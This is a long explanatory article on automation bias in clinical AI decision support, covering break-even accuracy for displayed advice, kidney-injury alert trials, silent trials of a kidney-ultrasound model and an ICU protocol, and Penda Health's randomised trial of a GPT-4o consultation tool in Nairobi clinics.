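With the example's other values, this is 0.48 ÷ 0.555, or about 86.5%, for w = 1, and 1.44 ÷ 1.515, or about 95%, for w = 3. A tool with 86% accuracy would beat the nurse, who would be right about 84% of the time alone, and would still make her slightly less accurate. (This treats the switching rates as fixed, although a more accurate tool may raise both g and h.)

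The missing premise is easier to see if u stands for the nurse's overall unaided accuracy. The same net effect is then:

net effect = g(a − u) + (1 − a)u₀(g − wh)

The common argument includes only the first term, which is positive whenever the tool is more accurate than the nurse. The second term is negative whenever wh is larger than g. The argument therefore holds if the nurse accepts right corrections at least as readily as wrong ones, after allowing for how much worse the harmful switches are. In the example, the first term is 2.75 percentage points, and the second is −0.8 points when w is 1 and −10.4 points when w is 3.

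### Break-even accuracy in two experiments

Chanda's dermatologists met this condition for any weight up to about 1.8, since they made 64% of the possible helpful switches and 35% of the possible harmful ones. Clinicians did worse in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, an experiment on choosing antidepressants. Their accuracy was 35.7% with no recommendation. A correct recommendation raised it by 2.7 points to 38.4%, while an incorrect one lowered it by 5.8 points to 29.9%.

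These two averages correspond to (1 − u₁)g and u₀h in the formula, so we can use them to estimate the break-even accuracy. With equal weights, it is 5.8 ÷ 8.5, or about 68%. A tool that was right 60% of the time would be far more accurate than these clinicians and would still make them slightly worse. The estimate is rough because the gain from correct advice was not statistically significant. If the true gain is zero, only a perfect tool would break even.

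*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* tested general practitioners on skin lesions with fictitious AI advice. Correct advice raised their diagnostic accuracy on everyday cases from 73.6% to 86.8%, half the possible improvement. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. With effects of this size, an AI would have to be right about 65% of the time to avoid net harm if helpful and harmful changes of diagnosis matter equally, and about 85% of the time if harmful ones are three times as bad. The doctors' confidence also rose by 5.7 points after wrong advice, so they would have had little reason to suspect that it had misled them.

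### Why a harmful switch may matter more

The value of w is greater than 1 only when harmful switches cause more serious errors than helpful switches correct, because a missed emergency that the display causes is no worse than an identical one that it prevents.

Suppose treating a stable patient as urgent does 1 unit of harm and missing an emergency does 6. If 10% of the helpful switches catch emergencies and the rest remove false alarms, the average helpful switch prevents 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 units of harm. If 70% of the harmful switches miss emergencies and the rest add false alarms, the average harmful switch causes 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 units, so w is 4.5 / 1.5 = 3.

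Overall accuracy does not show this. If one patient in ten is an emergency, software that labels everyone "low risk" is 90% accurate. Every nurse's error it corrected would be a false alarm, and every correct decision it reversed would become a missed emergency, so w would be 6. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors the tool makes and which of the nurse's errors it corrects.

A tool's accuracy may also change when clinicians use it on new patients. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that checks ECGs for structural heart disease. Developers can check its answers only in patients who also had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Doctors order those scans for selected patients, so the disease may be rarer among everyone who has an ECG. If so, a larger share of the software's positive results would be false.

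### When the tool and the nurse fail on the same patients

In the worked example, the nurse does nearly as well on the cases the tool gets wrong as on the rest. But faint symptoms can cause the nurse and the tool to get the same case wrong. Without the model's help, the lung pathologists were right in only 28% of the readings where the model was wrong.

In the next table, the nurse's overall accuracy is still 84.5%, the tool's is still 90%, and the switching rates are the same as before. The only thing that changes is how often the nurse and the tool are wrong on the same cases.

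| Nurse's unaided accuracy where the tool is wrong | Both wrong | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Net effect, w = 1 | Net effect, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 6.75% | 4.8% | +1.95 points | −7.65 points |
| 50% | 5% | 5.25% | 3.0% | +2.25 points | −3.75 points |
| 20% | 8% | 3.75% | 1.2% | +2.55 points | +0.15 points |

When the tool and the nurse tend to fail on the same patients, the display does less damage because the nurse would have judged fewer of those patients correctly without it. With w = 3, the same tool goes from clearly harmful to roughly neutral. A tool of a given accuracy is most dangerous if it fails on patients whom the nurse would have judged correctly, as happened with the easy cases in the Ohio State experiment.

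Overlap between the nurse's errors and the tool's also limits how accurate the pair can be. Both are wrong for 8% of patients in the bottom row, so even a nurse who always knew which answer to believe could be right for only 92%, compared with 98% in the top row. The table does not include any harm from false reassurance when both are wrong.

Separate accuracy figures for the tool and the nurse don't show how the two overlap, so researchers have to compare the tool's answer with the nurse's unaided answer for the same patients. A silent run that records both answers can provide a, u₁ and u₀, but not g or h, because nobody sees the tool's advice.

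### A simulation of minimum accuracy for nurses

Hospitals might like a simple rule for how accurate a tool must be before they show it to nurses. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, estimated such thresholds by simulation. In his model, a nurse's reliance on the AI depends on its accuracy, her experience and the complexity of the task. The error rate is then:

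error = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

For a nurse with no experience doing a highly complex task, the published coefficients put her reliance on the AI at about 0.67 + 0.30 × accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time, she relies on it in 88% of decisions, and her error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%. If it is right 90% of the time, her reliance rises to 94%, but her error rate falls to about 9%.

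Tajima simulated 27 combinations of accuracy, experience and complexity, with 10,000 trials of each. He also calculated the accuracy needed to keep errors below various targets:

| Nurse and task | Errors below 5% | Errors below 10% | Errors below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience, high complexity | 94.9% | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| No experience, low complexity | 92.5% | 84.5% | 67.0% |
| Ten years' experience, high complexity | 94.2% | 87.9% | 74.0% |
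| Ten years' experience, low complexity | 90.9% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The thresholds are far less precise than their decimals make them look. Tajima estimated the baseline level of reliance, and how it rises with accuracy, from nine averages in three experiments with 3,502 participants. The participants were online crowdworkers predicting whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Tajima warns that the thresholds are illustrative, not standards for nursing, and that researchers still need to test the model on nurses.

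He considers the ranking of users and tasks more useful than the exact figures, but the calibration data don't support the ranking either. He counted every crowdworker as having no experience and the dating task as moderately complex, so the data can't show how either factor changes reliance. He chose those effects on theoretical grounds before running the simulation. Varying them by 20% up or down barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't show that the effects he chose are right for nurses.

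The data probably also overstate reliance, because they mostly measure agreement. In one of the experiments, the model was right half the time and workers agreed with it in 64% of cases. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement.

The thresholds also differ from the break-even formula in that they limit how many errors the AI may cause without weighing them against the errors it prevents. Tajima's main model assumes that the nurse is always right when she doesn't follow the AI, so she would make no errors alone and any imperfect tool would make her worse.

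He addresses part of this problem in a second version, where the nurse can also be wrong when she overrides the AI. If an inexperienced nurse working alone on a highly complex task would be right 60% of the time, the AI must be 91.7% accurate to keep their joint error rate below 10%. But even a 70%-accurate AI would cut her error rate from 40% to about 31%, so a hospital that insisted on the 10% target would reject a tool that prevented more than a fifth of her errors.

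This second version assumes, as the common argument does, that the nurse follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, so a more accurate tool always helps her. Tajima also tried a variant in which nurses catch some of the wrong advice, which lowers the accuracy the tool needs, but did not try one in which they follow wrong advice more readily than right advice.

He puts general-purpose language models at 50% to 70% accuracy on complex clinical tasks, citing 2024 research. That range already looks dated, because Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5 without retrieval correctly answered 77.1% of open-ended questions based on recent dermatology case reports. The tasks differ, but a hospital would still need a current figure for its own task before using any threshold.

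### Kidney-injury alerts in six hospitals

In all of these calculations, harm comes from wrong advice, but a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in kidney function, raised the possibility that correct advice can also do harm. The condition often has no symptoms and doctors often miss it, so many hospitals had introduced alerts, assuming that earlier recognition would help patients.

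*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) randomised 6,030 adult inpatients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software checked each patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the displayed arm, doctors and other staff who could place orders saw a pop-up alert that the patient had acute kidney injury, which also offered a set of relevant tests. Nurses did not receive the pop-up. In the hidden arm, the software logged the alert without showing it, and staff gave usual care.

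The primary outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It was almost equally common in both arms, but the results differed between hospitals:

| | Alert displayed | Alert hidden | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome, all six hospitals | 21.3% | 20.9% | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Primary outcome, two non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |
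| Deaths, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Deaths, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the displayed arm and 33 in the hidden arm. Wilson and colleagues think chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It shrank but remained after they adjusted for patients' characteristics, with a relative risk of 1.58. The death rate in the hidden arm also matched the rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low.

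The comparison between teaching and non-teaching hospitals warrants caution, however. Although the researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, they chose this grouping only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and a division chosen because it fits the data tends to look more convincing than it should. The two non-teaching hospitals also contributed only 765 patients.

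Death rates across the whole trial were equal, at 8.9% in each arm. The displayed arm had about 27 more deaths at the non-teaching hospitals and about 28 fewer at the teaching hospitals than expected from the hidden-arm rates. The alerts may have caused some deaths and prevented others, or the opposite results in the two groups of hospitals may be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and say it is premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. They had assumed minimal risk, and relied on that to enrol patients without asking for consent. They also write that this assumption "proved incorrect", but this subgroup finding is not enough to establish that.

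### How a correct alert could harm a patient

The alerts were almost never wrong. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients (about 0.2%) turned out not to have acute kidney injury, and they had been flagged because of laboratory errors. If the decision were only whether the patient had the condition, the net-effect formula would predict almost pure benefit. Staff did recognize the condition more often, recording it for 70% of patients in the displayed arm and 63% in the hidden arm.

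Recognizing acute kidney injury helps a patient only if it leads to better care, and the condition has many causes and no proven general treatment. A doctor who reads a correct alert may order intravenous fluids, which help a dehydrated patient but can overload someone with a failing heart. In the trial, staff ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients when they saw the alert and 34.8% when they did not. To apply the formula here, researchers would have to count whether decisions about fluids were right or wrong, rather than whether diagnoses were.

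The researchers first suspected that fluids explained the deaths, but their analysis did not support this. They also could not explain the deaths by medication, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who received the alert or the number of other alerts. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted staff from more important care, or made them feel they had to act, perhaps for fear of being sued. Melissa Beebe drew blood after the sepsis alert for a similar reason, although she thought the alert was wrong.

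Later evidence suggests that an alert's effect depends on the care it recommends. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with 9% less progression to more severe injury overall, and 15% less when they came with recommendations for care. Alerts were also associated with 16% more dialysis, which may mean that more patients received timely treatment or that more received treatment they did not need. The review rated the certainty of the dialysis finding as very low.

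Wilson's group also tested a more specific alert, for patients taking drugs that could further damage their kidneys (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). The trial had more than 5,000 participants, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022). Clinicians who saw the alert stopped more of the drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes, though that result deserves the same caution as the one from the non-teaching hospitals.

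Accurate predictions can also cause harm when acting on them makes them come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem. Suppose a score predicts death for 100 patients, of whom 60 would die with full treatment. If doctors respond by withholding treatment and 90 die, the score's accuracy for this group rises from 60% to 90% because 30 more people have died, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy would think the score had improved.

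Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that displaying AI output is itself an intervention, and that researchers should measure its effect on patients as they would for any other intervention.

### The cost of withholding a useful tool

Hiding a useful tool from clinicians can also lead to deaths, because unaided clinicians make many serious mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. Withholding CORA from Chanda's dermatologists would have prevented 23 harmful switches but also 110 helpful ones. In the worked example with equal weights, hiding the tool would lead to 195 more wrong decisions per 10,000 patients.

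There is some evidence that hiding kidney alerts from clinicians can harm patients too. Wilson and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients with acute kidney injury, in which mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after the hospitals introduced decision support. If the software caused the fall, hiding it would mean eight more deaths for every 1,000 such patients. Mortality among patients without kidney injury did not change during that time, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation.

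*Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?* also found fewer deaths in hospital after one institution introduced alerts, though longer-term mortality did not change significantly. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* found that deaths fell in a Brazilian hospital that combined an alert with a package of recommended care. More patients stayed at the mildest stage of kidney injury after the change. The alert may have stopped their condition from worsening, or the hospital may have been treating milder cases by then.

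Nonrandomised studies have been more favourable to these alerts than randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier nonrandomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, and three randomised trials with less encouraging results. The benefit may therefore be smaller than the nonrandomised studies suggest, or absent.

Combining both kinds of study, Chen and colleagues estimate 161 deaths per 1,000 patients with alerts and 167 without. The confidence interval for the effect of alerts runs from 18 fewer deaths to 5 more. A hospital with 1,000 such patients a year that kept its alert hidden would most likely have six more deaths a year, but it might instead prevent a few. This is a serious argument against hiding a promising tool indefinitely.

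This argument is weaker against a limited trial. If the hospital randomised 500 patients over six months, the alert would be hidden for 250 of them, and on the same estimate one or two more of those patients would be expected to die. If the hospital displayed the alert to everyone and the excess deaths at the non-teaching hospitals were real, it could lose 70 patients per 1,000. Without a group for whom the alert was hidden, the hospital would also find it much harder to tell that the alert was responsible.

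People may still prefer to hide a tool because the harm from displaying it is easier to see. A hospital can trace an error to the screen when a nurse follows a wrong score, but normally nobody finds out when a hidden tool would have corrected her. Shadow mode reveals these missed opportunities because the software logs its answer for every patient. In the worked example, the log would show 1,350 patients whom the tool judged correctly and the nurse misjudged, but not that she would have corrected only half of those errors if she had seen the tool's answers.

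## A silent trial of a kidney-ultrasound model

In the simplest form of shadow mode, the model's output stays hidden for every patient, and researchers later compare the logged predictions with what happened. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for this method.

Hospitals were already running silent trials in the 2010s. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* describes a 12-week silent test that began in August 2018. A daily email listed the patients above the model's threshold and a sample of those below it. A hospitalist (a doctor who looks after inpatients) reviewed 95 patients and expected 74 to benefit from supportive care. The model went live that October, but some problems remained. In the next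 nine months, 27 of its 104 high-risk predictions were badly timed, including 11 for patients entering hospice care.

At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022, *The silent trial*) ran a silent trial of a model that estimates from ultrasound images whether an infant's kidney is obstructed. The model is for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. In some infants it resolves without treatment, while others have an obstruction and need surgery. Doctors typically repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have a scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter. The researchers hoped the model would spare some children the invasive tests and bring others to surgery sooner.

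From August to December 2020, the clinical team assessed and treated children as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the ultrasound images from each visit and recorded its predictions, which the clinical team did not see. The researchers later collected the decisions about surgery and compared them with the predictions.

Software can automate much of this work. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly searches a pathology laboratory's records for eligible cases, sends each slide to the model and stores the result. The model stays frozen, so all the results come from the same version. The system also logs failed jobs and can attach information that arrives later. Three institutions have used it to test a model that predicts a lung-cancer mutation from images of stained tissue.

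### A fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.50

Kwong's team measured the model mainly by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen affected patient than to a randomly chosen unaffected one. With ties counting as half:

AUC = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The first silent run covered 523 kidney scans from 150 children. Of these scans, 136 were of obstructed kidneys and 387 were not, so there were 136 × 387 = 52,632 pairs of one obstructed and one unobstructed kidney to rank.

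The next table gives the AUC at each stage. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it did not flag.

| Model | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of kidney added | First silent run | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
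| Image format corrected | First silent run | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Format corrected, retrained on more data | Second silent run | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent run, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The confidence interval for its AUC was 0.50 to 0.50, whereas random scores for this many scans would give an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.56. The model had probably given almost every scan the same score, which would make nearly every pair of obstructed and unobstructed kidneys a tie.

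The researchers suspected three causes. The children in the silent run were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42%, compared with 36%). The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustments. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

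The main cause was a difference in file format. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep all of it. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 for the version that also used age and side.

That improvement is slightly overstated because the researchers found the repair by trying changes on the same scans. The second silent run, with 711 scans from 202 children, was a fairer test. Its AUC of 0.92 reflects both the repair and the retraining, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

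If the hospital had displayed the first version's predictions, clinicians would have seen a warning for all 387 unobstructed scans. They would probably have noticed that the model flagged everyone and stopped using it. A fault that affected one scan in ten would be harder to notice at the bedside, so a log of predictions and outcomes would be more useful for finding it.

### False alarms after the repair

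The repaired model's AUC was higher than the original AUC, but its specificity was lower (52%, compared with 69%). AUC measures only how well the model ranks obstructed kidneys above unobstructed ones, while sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cutoff above which the model flags a kidney. The researchers had chosen a cutoff intended to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but in the second silent run it caught 99% and raised more false alarms.

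At that cutoff, the model would have flagged about 74 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and 305 of the 636 unobstructed ones. Four out of five flags would have been false. A family might accept this if a flag led only to another ultrasound, but not if it led straight to a catheter. The hospital could use the silent data to choose a higher cutoff before anyone saw a flag, but it would then need to test that cutoff on new patients.

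Kwong and colleagues also checked the model on subgroups of children and found a sensitivity above 90% in each. The evidence for girls is weak because only six of the obstructed scans came from girls. The model caught all six, but its true sensitivity for girls could still be little more than 50%.

Software that updates its score throughout a hospital stay can produce many more false alarms than its AUC suggests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for a widely available sepsis model when each hospital stay counted once. When each prediction counted separately, the AUC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

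Nurses may not tolerate that many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recounts how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. A silent run lets a hospital count the alerts in advance, but it can't show how many would lead nurses to start ignoring them.

### Surgery as the reference standard

Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction. They acknowledge that whether a child has surgery depends on the surgeon's judgement, the family's preferences and changing guidelines. A prediction of "obstructed" therefore counted as right if the surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered anyway, and as a false alarm if the surgeon wrongly decided against operating.

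Using the surgeon's decision as the reference standard limits what the trial can contribute to the study of automation bias. The surgeon is right by definition, and every disagreement counts as a model error. The trial therefore could not find any cases where showing the prediction might have changed the surgeon's decision for the better.

The rate of surgery also varies between hospitals. In *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis*, it was 12% among patients in Toronto, 5% at Stanford and 67% at a third hospital. The hospitals may have included children with very different degrees of illness, so the gap doesn't measure disagreement between surgeons. But a model that learned from decisions in Toronto could look inaccurate at another hospital partly because its surgeons had a different threshold for operating.

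Some predictions are easier to check without relying on a clinician's judgement. For example, a laboratory can test a tumour for the mutation that the pathology model predicts. Other outcomes can be recorded exactly but still depend partly on clinicians' decisions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run in which a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions. Length of stay depends partly on when a doctor decides to send the patient home.

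Clinicians' judgement can also enter through the data the model uses. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that an order for a blood test may show that a doctor already suspects something. They cite an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score used in many American hospitals. Its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment.

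In a silent trial, such a model could get credit for warning staff about patients they were already worried about. Yang and colleagues recommend testing it on predictions made before the first recorded sign of suspicion, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. The test is imperfect because a nurse may worry for an hour before anyone orders anything. The result also varies between models, and for an updated version of the Epic model, a similar restriction lowered the AUC only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across sites.

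### An intensive-care trial that was silent only for the care team

For some predictions, the hospital's records contain no adequate reference standard. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem with a model that estimates children's risk of deterioration in a 42-bed intensive care unit, also at the Hospital for Sick Children. The team had trained the model to predict cardiac arrests, but children deteriorate in many other ways. If staff noticed a child getting worse and prevented a crisis, the records might show no event, and a correct warning would look like a false alarm.

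Their protocol, published without results, therefore asks clinicians to judge the risk. The staff responsible for the patients do not see the predictions. The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not directly responsible for patient care while taking part. At each bedside, a trainee follows these steps:

1. She scans a code that identifies the patient.
2. She records her own estimate of the risk, before seeing the model's.
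3. She unmasks a graph of the model's estimates over time and drags the latest point to wherever she thinks it should be.
4. She can add a note explaining the correction.

The researchers planned to run the trial for six months, which could cover as many as 1,200 patients. To avoid anchoring, they require trainees to make a first estimate before seeing the model's prediction. Comparing it with the second estimate shows how much the trainee's estimate changed after seeing the prediction. Because the predictions are shown to trainees but not used in patient care, the trial can measure a response to advice only from people who don't have to act on it.

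The trainee makes the second estimate by moving the model's own point, so if she leaves the point alone, her answer is the model's answer. This could produce more anchoring than asking her to enter a new estimate. The protocol also uses the corrected estimate to judge the model's performance. If seeing the model's prediction influenced the correction, the model would look better, so the first estimate would be a safer standard.

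When a trainee returns to a patient, even her first estimate may not be fully unaided. She may remember the earlier graph, and the software lets her read other trainees' notes. She might also tell the child's doctor about an alarming prediction, and the trial would then no longer be silent for that patient. The researchers could reduce the first problem by analysing each trainee's first visit to each patient separately.

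### What silent trials usually report

Most silent trials examine clinicians less closely than this protocol does. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Campanella and colleagues note that these came from 16 countries. The trials overwhelmingly reported AUC and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the model's output against the actual condition of patients at the site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The trials also included relatively little study of how people would use the software.

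Some of this neglect is understandable, since clinicians cannot react to output they don't see. But researchers can still study how the software would fit into clinical work. Kwong and colleagues found that new users could get a prediction in under a minute on average. They also surveyed 44 patients and families, 68% of whom supported the use of AI in their care.

No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international consortium, is developing guidance. Besides accuracy, McCradden and colleagues want trials to assess whether the software fits the local workflow, whether it performs fairly for local groups of patients, and what patients think of it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic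 research* proposes more specific requirements, including ethics review, checks for bias in subgroups, and tests with deliberately difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. She co-authored both Toronto papers and the scoping review, so much of the case for silent trials comes from people who run them. The kidney trial supports her argument, because a hospital that relied on the original AUC of 0.90 would have installed a model that flagged everyone. But a mandatory trial could also give false reassurance if a hospital treated a good AUC as permission to display the output. The guidance would need to make clear that passing a silent trial justifies testing the display but doesn't show that the display is safe.

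### The limits of a hidden log

A silent trial can measure several things that bear on automation bias, provided the researchers record enough:

| Quantity | What the researchers must record |
|---|---|
| Local accuracy | Each prediction, and a reference standard for the same patient |
| Data faults | Missing inputs, changes of format, and failed or late predictions |
| Alert volume | Every prediction above the proposed cutoff |
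| Unaided decisions | What clinicians decided, and when |
| How often the tool is wrong where the clinician is right | The prediction, the unaided decision, and a reference standard independent of both |

The last quantity limits the damage that wrong advice can do. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, only the tool was right about 1,350 of them and only the nurse was right about 800. Displaying the output would lead to 1,350 more right decisions if she accepted every correct suggestion and rejected every wrong one, and 800 fewer if she did the opposite. A silent trial can establish this range but cannot show where in it the real effect would fall.

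The range can be enough to reject a tool. If the tool corrected only ten of the nurse's errors in 10,000 patients, it would hardly be worth the cost of installing, even if the nurse responded ideally to its advice. The range is rarely enough to approve a tool, because almost any imperfect tool will sometimes be wrong where the nurse is right.

A hospital might estimate the effect of displaying the output by using switching rates from published experiments. In the example, the rates of Chanda's dermatologists would give about 580 more correct decisions, compared with 195 at the invented rates used earlier. Either estimate could be badly wrong for a particular ward, because people respond differently to different tools and tasks. The calculation also leaves out any false reassurance when the nurse and the tool are both wrong. To measure how its own staff respond, the hospital has to show the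 output to some clinicians and hide it from a comparison group.

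## Shadow mode as the comparison group in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ran a comparison of this kind in early 2025 with a tool called AI Consult. As Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe it, the tool reviews each visit while the clinician is still writing it up. Whenever she completes part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends her notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The response appears in one of three colours:

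- green, a tick that means the model has no concerns
- yellow, a bell that she can open or ignore
- red, a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before going on, although she can then leave her decision as it was

The users were clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya after three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Penda randomly chose half of those in each of 15 clinics to see AI Consult. After some departures, this left 57 clinicians in the displayed arm and 49 in the hidden arm, where the tool ran in shadow mode. The comparison ran from 30 January to 18 April. (The paper gives the total as 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.)

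### What the hidden alerts revealed

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians were acting on the tool was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response on any part of the record was red. At the start, this rate was 35% to 40% both in the arm where clinicians saw the alerts and in the arm where the alerts were hidden, so displaying them was having very little effect. Managers who saw only the displayed arm's rate might have assumed that clinicians were dealing with most of the alerts.

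Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good, and looked for reasons why clinicians weren't acting on them. When they watched clinicians at work, they found that responses were arriving too slowly. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and from March, managers and colleagues coached the displayed arm to document during the visit and act on the alerts. The two arms then diverged:

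| | Alerts displayed | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that began red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
| Visits that began red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Visits that ended red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Visits that ended red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

A visit "began red" if the first response on any part of the record was red. By the end of the study, 35% of visits in the displayed arm began red and 20% ended red, a drop of 15 points. The share also fell by 5 to 10 points during visits in the hidden arm, where clinicians saw no alerts, presumably because they were finishing their notes or correcting their own oversights. Clinicians responding to alerts during the visit therefore probably account for only about 5 to 10 of the 15 points.

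The rest of the gap between the arms existed before the visit's first responses. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Penda was still adjusting the model's instructions in February, which could have reduced the number of red responses on its own, but the rate in the hidden arm stayed level. Earlier alerts in the same visit could also make later parts of the record less likely to begin red, but this is not the whole explanation, because the rate also fell for the history, which clinicians write first.

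### Fewer errors on the record

To find out whether care had improved, the researchers gave 108 physicians the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which arm each visit came from, or that the study concerned an AI tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, errors were less common in the displayed arm:

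| | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error | Error rate, hidden | Error rate, displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The error rates are approximate and are calculated from the first two columns. In the first month, when about the same number of visits ended red in each arm, the reductions were 6.4% and 4.3%, neither statistically significant. This supports the idea that errors fell because clinicians acted on the alerts. However, the coaching began at the same time and was aimed at the displayed arm, so the study measures the combined effect of the display and the coaching. Some clinicians might have improved without the alerts if a colleague had reviewed their notes with them every week.

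The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them rated each of 1,387 visits, and their kappa for treatment errors was 0.22. At these error rates, that means they agreed on about 61% of visits, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Random disagreement tends to make a difference between two groups look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the reductions.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long in the displayed arm and 490 in the hidden arm, and physicians may rate the same care higher when the note is fuller. Note length affects judgments about prescriptions less, and the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the displayed arm. At least some of the improvement was therefore probably in the care itself.

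OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 also rated the notes, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did, at 21.5% and 19.1% respectively. The physicians' figure is safer to rely on because clinicians in the displayed arm had spent weeks revising their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and other models from the same company may favour the same style.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the displayed arm and 4.3% in the hidden arm said they were not feeling better, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients gave no answer, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. The share of patients who went elsewhere for care was a poor measure of quality, because patients did so less often when a physician judged that they had received inappropriate medicine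 (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

The improvement also required more of clinicians' time, a median of 16.4 minutes per visit in the displayed arm compared with 13.0 in the hidden arm. At Penda's volume of more than 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add up to about 57 hours of clinicians' time a day.

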